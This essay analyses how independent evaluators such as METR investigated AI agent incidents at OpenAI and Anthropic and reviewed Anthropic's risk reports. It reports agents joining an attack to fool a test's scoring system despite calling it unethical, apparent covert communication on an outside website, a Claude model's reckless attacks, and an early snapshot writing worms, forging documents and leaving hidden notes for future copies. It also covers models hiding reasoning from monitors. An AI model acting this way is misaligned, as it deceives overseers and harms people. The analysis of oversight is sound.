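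The investigators also estimated how much was still missing by picking 100 messages at random from a separate record of the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Some transcripts had gaps, so the data captured a bit over 90% of the activity. An evaluator that receives only the files a developer has selected can't do this check. But the investigators had no right to the additional days or data. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan, they would have had to write their report from less than a quarter of the transcripts.

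The investigators never got to use the model most responsible for the incident, an unreleased research model that ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Some commentators suspected that OpenAI was protecting research secrets, though locking up a model that has just taken part in a cyberattack is also a reasonable precaution. As a result, the investigators couldn't rerun the model to test their explanations.

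### Free credits and an AI assistant from the same company

METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but the investigators used roughly $400,000 of free credits in six days to read and summarise the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute over the three visits. Without the increase, they would have analysed much less in the same time.

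Sol was an awkward choice of assistant, since it had run the other 5% or so of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to spell out that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy review the same episode, it suggested the first might have overstated the problem. Sol also made ordinary mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data in an early chart. The investigators did not catch it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

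The investigators would still have needed AI assistance with more time, though more time would have helped. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. A transcript of two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, which would take a person around 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three investigators working full-time for eight weeks could read about ten transcripts of that length.

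The investigators could have checked Sol against a second model from outside OpenAI. Sending confidential transcripts to a competitor's servers would have been hard to justify, but they could have run a model with downloadable weights on OpenAI's own machines. An agreement for a large incident should settle this in advance, because a two-day visit is too short to set up another model.

### What they could publish

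OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the high-level scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Nearly all their evidence was non-public, so OpenAI could have removed the basis for almost any finding. The investigators would have needed its permission to explain publicly why they disagreed with it.

The exception for scope and terms was still valuable. OpenAI's published contract excerpts treat an agreement's terms as confidential, and under that wording readers might never have learned who chose the dates. The exception probably also gave the investigators some leverage. A report based on 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected would have looked weak, and OpenAI could not easily have stopped them from disclosing that limitation. It could avoid the embarrassment by giving them more data. The investigators themselves, however,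 credited OpenAI's willingness to share.

OpenAI's most visible restriction was on quoting the agents' chain of thought. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw excerpts, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others, marking the paraphrases with curly brackets and noting where they weren't sure what the original meant. OpenAI also redacted some numbers, some information about how it had trained and used the main model, and part of the name one agent had given itself.

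Readers lose something when the agents' reasoning is paraphrased, because it was often terse and odd, and an outside expert would want to check, among other things, how it was interpreted. But if the limit is on the number of excerpts and the investigators can choose which thirty to quote, the developer can't remove the most embarrassing one just by calling it sensitive, as it could if each excerpt needed separate approval.

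In its redaction summary statement, METR reported no problems apart from omissions that the report itself noted. The statement covers only redactions, so METR did not have to mention the causes in training, which were out of scope. A developer that wants to avoid an uncomfortable subject is therefore better off excluding it from the scope than redacting it later. Wijk and colleagues countered this by listing what was out of scope, but the list helps only readers who reach it.

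OpenAI also gave feedback on matters other than confidentiality, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They did not publish a list of the changes. Some of the edits may well have improved the report, but emphasis matters in a 91-page document because journalists will read a finding in the opening summary and may never reach it on page 70.

As in its pilot with four companies, METR admitted that concern for its relationships with developers had affected its judgement calls, this time during drafting, editing and redaction. It also said that, beyond protecting its own access, it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outside researchers in after serious incidents. If OpenAI suffered for its openness, the next company might investigate alone. This concern is legitimate and in the public interest, but it gives an evaluator a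 reason to be lenient with any company that cooperates, and readers cannot tell how lenient METR was.

### Was the inquiry independent?

Some critics objected mainly to the scope. In a September 9 letter (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal cited *New York Times* reporting that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only a single week. The claim about the data is roughly right, although the formal period was longer. He asked OpenAI whether it had refused any of the investigators' requests, and whether they had seen complete logs of the agents' instructions for the whole operation.

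The METR and Redwood investigators had access to OpenAI's transcripts and staff, but their agreement excluded the question of whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern. The letter also describes how, after the report came out, researchers without any such agreement found evidence that it did: nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had apparently used the site to communicate for weeks. The investigators may have missed this evidence because of their narrow scope.

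Other commentators thought the investigators should have publicly withdrawn once they knew that important activity fell outside the period their investigation covered. The investigators had some bargaining power, because a withdrawal would have embarrassed OpenAI after it had publicly announced that it would work with METR (quoted in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). But a withdrawal would also have left the public with only OpenAI's own 37-page account of the incident.

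The investigators' report added enough to justify their decision to stay. They found that the agents could already produce the answers to the test and were mainly trying to learn how it was scored so they could fool the scoring system, whereas media accounts had commonly described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. They also reported that more than 90% of the agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack, although agents recognised that it was out of scope and unethical. OpenAI let the investigators publish this, which is some evidence that it did not use its redaction power to protect its image.

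Harsher commentators denied that the report was independent at all. They pointed out that OpenAI could redact the text, and could respond to an unwelcome report by cutting off credits or choosing a different investigator next time. METR replied that it stood by its substantive claims and conclusions. It added that OpenAI had been very forthcoming and had supplied more data on request, and it called the exercise an "excellent precedent".

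METR's reply is a good reason to believe what the report contains, but METR doesn't address the critics' point about what the investigators could have published if they had found something worse. The praise for the precedent also seems too generous. The company deserves credit for inviting outsiders within days of an incident, but another company could now offer two days on site, choose the dates, and cite METR's approval.

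OpenAI published its own report on the same day. OpenAI had read the investigators' work and drew on it, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. Readers who saw the two reports together might easily have assumed that METR had checked both. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report left out the specific prompt its researchers had given the agents. The investigators' report at least describes the instructions, in which the researchers told each agent to use only one particular vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail.

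Two experts quoted by the news site Common Dreams made the broader criticism that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, working with outside experts such as METR. Their complaint is more about the lack of any public authority than about METR. Congress took an interest in the incident, and METR's president testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30 (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*; Painter, 2026).

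### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic moved more slowly. On August 31, a month after disclosing its first three incidents, it was still planning to work with METR, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026). It announced a signed agreement on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. METR gets "wide-ranging access", including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It can also talk to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs, but both sides must agree to any extension.

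METR also has far fewer events to explain at Anthropic. The four incidents there involved seven runs, each lasting between about 10 and 34 hours, with a single copy of Claude working alone. Eight weeks is 40 working days, or more than five per run, whereas at OpenAI three people had six days for about 1,300 transcripts. A small team could plausibly study all seven runs closely and use the remaining time to look for similar behaviour elsewhere.

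Access to other transcripts matters because Anthropic's first search missed an incident. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had overlooked and identified a fourth incident, from January. The prospect of an outside investigation thus improved Anthropic's own work before METR's began. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. In that search, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, so it would be useful for METR to check a sample of those that Claude cleared.

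The permission for staff to share confidential information could be just as useful, because an employee who doubts the company's explanation can tell METR why without breaching confidentiality. At OpenAI, the investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers and found many of them forthcoming, but did not report a general permission of this kind.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. It revised that assessment in September, concluding that Claude had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now considers the incidents serious but not a new kind of misalignment. METR is investigating the same incidents, so its findings will bear directly on that judgement. Anthropic has also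 released the transcript of the run that worries it most, which lets people outside METR check part of the analysis.

Anthropic's summary of the agreement describes METR's access and time, but not who may redact METR's report or whether METR needs approval to publish. Those terms would matter most if METR disagreed with Anthropic. Anthropic's general policy for external reviewers is generous, but METR has disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed one of METR's reviews of the company's risk reports, so past practice doesn't establish which terms apply here. If Anthropic published the redaction terms before METR finished, readers wouldn't have to wonder whether the findings had influenced those terms.

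Eight weeks after the announcement was November 4, though METR may have started later or received an extension. In late November, METR's list of updates still included no report on the incidents.

The incidents have also affected the terms for ordinary evaluations. All four happened in a test environment built by an outside partner, which had accidentally left it connected to the internet. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It then asked every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, evaluators must isolate the test from the internet, check the isolation before each evaluation and monitor the model in real time. These requirements are sensible and might have prevented real harm in these incidents, but they make testing more expensive for small evaluators. An evaluator that needs internet access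 must now work out with Anthropic whether it can have it.

### Both agreements against METR's July proposal

METR wanted companies to keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly. The Decoder reports that a full investigation would cover what the agents did and why, and trace the behaviour to its causes in training.

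| Term | METR's proposal (July 28) | OpenAI inquiry (August 26) | Anthropic agreement (September 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Two days on site, later extended to six | Eight weeks, with extension by mutual agreement |
| Use of the models | Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only | Not specified in Anthropic's summary |
| Transcripts | Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300, nearly all from July 7–13 | Includes transcripts from outside the incident period |
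| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |
| Training data | Search it for similar behaviour | None; causes in training out of scope | Not specified in Anthropic's summary |
| Redaction | Proposes how to share findings | OpenAI could redact non-public information, except high-level scope and terms | Not specified in Anthropic's summary |

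METR's proposal allowed for narrower first investigations that could establish basic facts quickly, and the OpenAI inquiry fits that description. It took four weeks from agreement to publication, and the public would have waited much longer for a full investigation. OpenAI was also still working out what had happened while the investigators were there. But OpenAI had not committed to a second stage, which makes the inquiry harder to defend as a first one.

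Anthropic's terms are closer than OpenAI's to the proposal on transcripts, staff and time. They also address several of the complaints that had appeared two weeks earlier about the OpenAI inquiry. The two agreements are harder to compare on use of the models, which may be the most important kind of access for explaining an incident.

Anthropic's researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. The model stood down only when the evidence that the environment was real was unambiguous, and making this merely clearer did not meaningfully change its behaviour. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation was therefore a poor explanation for what it did. In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real, but it kept attacking in most of the other runs when the researchers reran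 it. The original transcript alone therefore looks more reassuring than the full set of runs.

The investigators at OpenAI could not run such experiments on the model behind 95% of the agents. They could read the reasons agents gave for joining the attack, but couldn't test whether the agents would have behaved differently if those reasons had not applied. Since OpenAI encrypted the model, it could presumably let investigators rerun it later on an isolated machine under supervision. Future agreements could require the developer to preserve the models involved and let investigators rerun them in this way.

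Training data is the other major gap. METR proposed that investigators use AI classifiers to search it for similar incidents, which would show how often a model encountered such behaviour in training. For a deeper investigation, researchers could remove part of the data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changed. This would be expensive, and developers guard their training methods closely. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of Claude's biased reasoning and found no definitive cause, but it suspects that newer training environments have reduced the problem. If METR can't examine the training data, it will have to take much of Anthropic's explanation on trust.

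## Have evaluators publicly contradicted developers?

An evaluator can publicly disagree with a developer in three ways. It can reject the developer's conclusion, for instance by reporting that a model has crossed a threshold when the developer concluded that it hadn't. It can accept the conclusion but reject the argument for it. Or it can report that the evidence isn't sufficient to answer the question.

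Evaluators often criticise developers' arguments, but they rarely reject the conclusions. The fullest record is METR's five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, published between October 2025 and November 2026. Apollo Research gave the bluntest advice some months earlier, and Anthropic published it.

### Apollo's advice on an early Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it disclosed in the system card that Apollo had tested an early snapshot and advised against deploying it inside or outside the company. Apollo had seen the snapshot try to write self-propagating worms, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, but thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

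Apollo's advice did not contradict a public claim by Anthropic, which had never said this snapshot was safe and did not release it. Nor did the advice concern a threshold determination. Anthropic's staff had seen similar behaviour in their own tests. They attributed it largely to the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions, which they reduced through further training.

Anthropic did not ask Apollo for a formal assessment of the final version, saying that it lacked time and that its own related measures showed improvement. At release, the public therefore had only Anthropic's assurance about the final version, since Apollo's warning concerned an early checkpoint that was not publicly available. Some outside support came five months later, when METR concluded in its first review that the risk from the released model was low. During that review, Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo about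 the early checkpoint and gave METR evidence about a "deceptive AI" persona in early snapshots and how staff had dealt with it.

### The October 2025 pilot

That review covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed sabotage risk, meaning the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible for the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. They wrote the report as practice for obligations that Anthropic's policy might later impose.

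METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes more than two months of exchanges with Anthropic. METR read the unredacted report, an unredacted draft of Anthropic's internal review, and sample data from the company's alignment tests. It also saw the internal evidence behind Anthropic's ruling that Opus 4 was below the company's autonomy threshold, but METR's published verdict addressed sabotage risk, not that ruling.

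METR agreed that the risk was low. It mainly objected to Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Anthropic had reasoned that a model would need to plan to conceal a bad motive, and that the planning would show up in its chain of thought. METR replied that training might teach a model not to mention such motives, so that it concealed them without planning to. For the same reason, a model might recognise an alignment test without writing that it had. METR also wanted to know how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of future models.

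METR's review led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. In its first answers to METR's assurance checklist, Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. METR could not have established this by testing the model, and the mistake came to light only because METR could ask a follow-up question. METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen the answers, but it had managed only one interview by the time it published.

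An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed three and nine, mostly because Anthropic had addressed METR's points. Anthropic read the review before publication, as the two organisations' NDA required, and made no changes to it.

### How METR judges redactions

Anthropic gave METR the report with and without its planned redactions and asked for public comment on them. METR used four criteria, and used them again in March 2026:

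- **Scope:** what kind of information the developer removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agrees with the reasons the developer gives in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether anything removed bears on METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

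In the pilot, the redactions were fairly small and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. They covered topics such as how the company filters training data and how its models differ across generations. METR accepted the stated reasons, which were to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information, but asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted material on differences in capability between Opus 4 and two related models. Anthropic then added that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Readers still couldn't see the estimate, but they knew what sort of evidence METR had relied on.

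METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applies the criteria to five redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had attributed four of them to intellectual property. METR found that one of those four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR also thought that Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside. Making these small corrections required having read the redacted text.

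The materiality criterion has a gap because it covers METR's disagreements, but redacted information may instead be the reason METR agrees. In the pilot, redacted information helped persuade METR that the report's conclusion also applied to Claude Opus 4.1. METR disclosed this, although the criterion did not strictly require it.

The criteria also cover only what Anthropic wrote into a report and then removed. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included information it had shared only in private correspondence, and some of that information was important. For example, Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to suspect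 undetected errors in the other experiments.

### Sixteen employees and a threshold

In its March review, METR again accepted Anthropic's conclusion, that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR had seen the five redacted passages and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions.

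Anthropic's argument depended on four key claims. METR agreed with three but wrote "Uncertain" beside the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's alignment assessment. METR expected the model to recognise many of the artificial test scenarios. It also knew of low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which made it suspect there was more. METR (2026) added that it was more confident in the overall conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

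One of METR's objections concerned the evidence for Anthropic's formal determination that Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated research. Anthropic relied primarily on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. According to the fuller account in the system card, three employees had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

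METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on respondents. Anthropic may have had good reason to ask again, since people do misread survey questions. But the change from five out of 16 to none makes a large difference to the evidence, and someone who read only the sabotage report would not have known about it. METR classed this as a minor issue and did not dispute the determination.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR dropped two significant and six minor objections. METR published reviews of both versions and advised readers to rely on its review of the original. If METR had published only its review of the revised version, readers could have thought its original review was much more favorable than it was.

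In May, METR reviewed another Anthropic report from February, which argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR additional non-public material. METR (2026) criticized the survey evidence in far more detail than before, objecting to the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research well before fully automating it.

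METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because, since the model's release, METR's own evaluations had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so.

Of METR's verdicts in these reviews, this one comes closest to rejecting a conclusion about risk. Later evidence suggests that Anthropic was right about the model, but the company did not have that evidence when it wrote the report. In METR's view, Anthropic was more confident than its published case justified. METR again published both an original and an updated review, and it expected Anthropic's public report to change in line with the update.

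### October 2026: agreement for different reasons

By the time of its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic had much more capable models to account for, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. The report makes the case against catastrophic misalignment through eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other forms of misalignment.

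Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this part of the report on October 20. They read the internal version but received no other evidence, and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

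The difference matters because models keep improving. If a model is safe because its developer has trained it well and can catch its misbehaviour, a somewhat more capable successor may be safe too. But if it is safe mostly because it isn't good enough at causing harm, the developer has to make the case for safety again with each new model, and will eventually be unable to. Anthropic and METR both called the risk low, but METR's verdict is much less reassuring about the next model.

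METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious objection because a "low risk" verdict is weak evidence of safety if dangerous models would often get it too, and readers can't tell from the verdict alone whether they would. Suppose, for illustration, that before reading a risk report you think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that the developer's methods rate 95% of safe models "low risk". If they also rate 80% of dangerous models "low risk", the verdict lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only to (0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.95), or about 17%. If they give that rating to only 10% of dangerous models, the chance falls to under 3%.

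The internal version of Anthropic's report included examples that the company withheld from the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have seen a long account of the monitoring without some of the most unfavourable evidence. In the pilot, by contrast, METR had judged that publishing the redacted details would do little for transparency or safety.

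METR also said publicly which of Anthropic's arguments it found convincing, even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Readers of the public report would otherwise not have known which arguments convinced an informed outsider. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR reported that it changed none of its conclusions during the company's review. It did make small wording changes and clarify some points in response to feedback.

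METR therefore accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. It held that the report could not settle the narrower question of whether the models were misaligned. The disagreement did not involve a threshold determination.

### November 2026: a disputed threshold

Two weeks later, METR challenged Anthropic's position on its "early warning threshold" for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

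METR had much better access this time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and read the private version of the risk report.

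A doubling of the pace of AI progress, driven largely by automation, can meet the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote about this in public and in private. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

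Anthropic was unsure whether it was below the threshold, but readers of the public report could reasonably have assumed it was confident. METR's finding contradicts the company's public wording more than its private opinion, and readers without the private version could not have known that the two differed.

METR did not say that the models had definitely crossed the threshold, and its later measurements show why that would have been hard. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, METR estimated that scores since October 2025 had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, again with a lot of uncertainty. The threshold is set at two, and the plausible values lie well to either side of it, so the evidence can't settle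 whether a model has crossed it, and in practice the developer decides.

METR could publish this verdict but not most of the reasons for its broader findings on acceleration. It saw evidence it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion.

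The redactions also apply to legislators. In November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, asked Anthropic about them. On December 4, White (2026) replied for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that it could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions about acceleration, but did not address whether the July models had crossed the threshold.

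### What Anthropic's policy requires

When Anthropic announced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it committed to appointing outside experts to review its risk reports. These reviewers would be familiar with AI safety research, have reason to be candid and have no major conflicts of interest. They would read each report with few or no redactions and publish a thorough review of Anthropic's reasoning and decisions. They may publish anything except confidential information. Anthropic's August report lists later changes to the policy's rules on redaction and on the governance and review of risk reports.

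METR's actual terms were worse than this in at least two of the five reviews, because Anthropic had the right to veto publication in March 2026 and again in October. METR said it had agreed to the October review before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and that it expected different terms in future. In November, METR described Anthropic's right to redact non-public information and did not mention a veto. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

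A bigger weakness is that Anthropic generally has to obtain a full review only if a model has passed the automated-research threshold, and Anthropic decides whether one has. If Anthropic estimates the acceleration at slightly less than twofold, the policy gives an outsider who thinks it is slightly more than twofold no right to a full review. METR was able to dispute the July position because Anthropic had invited it in anyway.

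Anthropic also chooses the reviewer. This matters little while it picks reviewers as willing to object as METR has been, but a company under more commercial pressure could choose one that has no major conflicts of interest and still tends to agree with it.

### Why are outright contradictions so rare?

The cases compare as follows.

| Case | Evaluator's public position | Kind of disagreement | Threshold determination at issue? |
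|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, early Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Do not deploy this version | Rejected deployment, but Anthropic had not claimed this version was safe | No |
| METR, pilot (October 2025) | Risk is low; parts of the case are overconfident | Accepted the conclusion, criticised the argument | No |
| Apollo, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Declined to give a formal assessment | Gave no verdict | No |
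| METR, Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Risk is very low; uncertain about one key claim | Accepted the conclusion, criticised the argument | Not directly, but METR criticised the survey behind one |
| METR, automated research (May 2026) | Risk is very low; the report doesn't establish it | Accepted the conclusion, rejected the argument | No |
| METR, misalignment (October 2026) | Risk is probably low; misalignment not ruled out | Accepted the conclusion, rejected much of the argument | No |
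| METR, automated research (November 2026) | Risk is low; models may have crossed the threshold | Evidence could not settle it | Yes |

METR's opinion on GPT-5.6 Sol also concerned a formal determination, but it supported OpenAI's.

Part of the explanation is that METR actually agreed with the developers. Most of the conclusions it reviewed were that the risk of catastrophe was low, which is easy to accept about models that still fail at many long tasks. METR disagreed more often about narrower claims, such as whether a model could hide its goals from a particular assessment. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is an even narrower question, so disputes should become more common as models approach it. The November review is consistent with this.

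Weak evidence is at least as much a reason as contract terms that evaluators rarely contradict developers. To reject a claim that risk is low, an evaluator needs evidence that it is high, and a flaw in the developer's argument is not such evidence. Showing that a survey of 16 people can't establish a model's safety, for example, doesn't show that the model is dangerous. An evaluator that finds the evidence poor will therefore usually criticise the argument or withhold a verdict. This favours the developer, which keeps its conclusion even when the contract is generous to the evaluator.

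It is harder to tell how much the terms contributed. Gyges argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke, and METR acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access. But METR published its harshest comments on Anthropic's safety case while the company held a veto. In March, METR was also free throughout to tell the public that it was reviewing the report, so a vetoed review would have been conspicuously missing. The published reviews give no sign that Anthropic suppressed a verdict, although they couldn't reveal a criticism that METR decided not to make.

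The terms have more clearly limited the reasons METR could give. In November, it told the public that Anthropic might have crossed a threshold but had to withhold much of what it knew about how fast the company's research was accelerating. Access to the private report also seems to have mattered. Without it, METR would not have known that Anthropic itself found a doubling plausible, and would have had a much weaker basis for disputing the claim "not yet by a factor of 2".

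All five reviews concern a developer that asked METR for a review and allowed unflattering ones to be published. A company that would have blocked publication is less likely to have asked for a review.

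## Do payment and publication terms change what auditors report?

Published research on AI can't establish whether payment and publication terms change what auditors report, because nobody has given similar developers different contracts and compared the resulting reports. Researchers have made roughly this comparison with pollution auditors in India. The evidence from clinical trials and database software is weaker, but it covers restrictions on publishing, which the Indian study did not test.

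### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Originally, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and air emissions, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper: auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports.

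Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants all considered these audits unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

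With the regulator's cooperation, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly chose 233 for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
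3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors at those plants had reported 7% of readings for suspended particulate matter, a form of air pollution, as above the legal limit, while the repeat checks found 59% above it. Auditors had also reported 73% of their readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, where only 19% of the repeat readings fell. They seem to have picked numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings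 falsely showed compliance.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This result is useful for AI, where arguments about evaluators easily turn into arguments about particular people's integrity.

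Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary), which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* expresses as a 28% cut in emissions. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of severe penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when it found readings more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time for readings up to one and a half times the limit. The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

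### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the researchers made all the changes together. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected the changes to depend on one another. An auditor whom nobody checks can keep a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants choose their auditors, an auditor can still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some checking. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

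There is some evidence about individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when the accuracy bonus began, and the other group showed no such jump. The bonus probably had a separate effect, though the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also found tentative evidence that the repeat checks helped, since audit firms reported more accurately at plants under the old rules after a recent check. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared the credit ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. This suggests that payment can matter by itself, but the study compared existing agencies and was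 not an experiment.

METR's refusal of fees resembles the central pool, since the company under assessment doesn't pay. But the developer still decides whether to invite METR back. Duflo and colleagues thought a central pool was unlikely to work alone, because plants could still shop for a favourable auditor. Apollo Research rules out fees that depend on the outcome, and AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, bars payment contingent on findings. Both rules have the same limitation.

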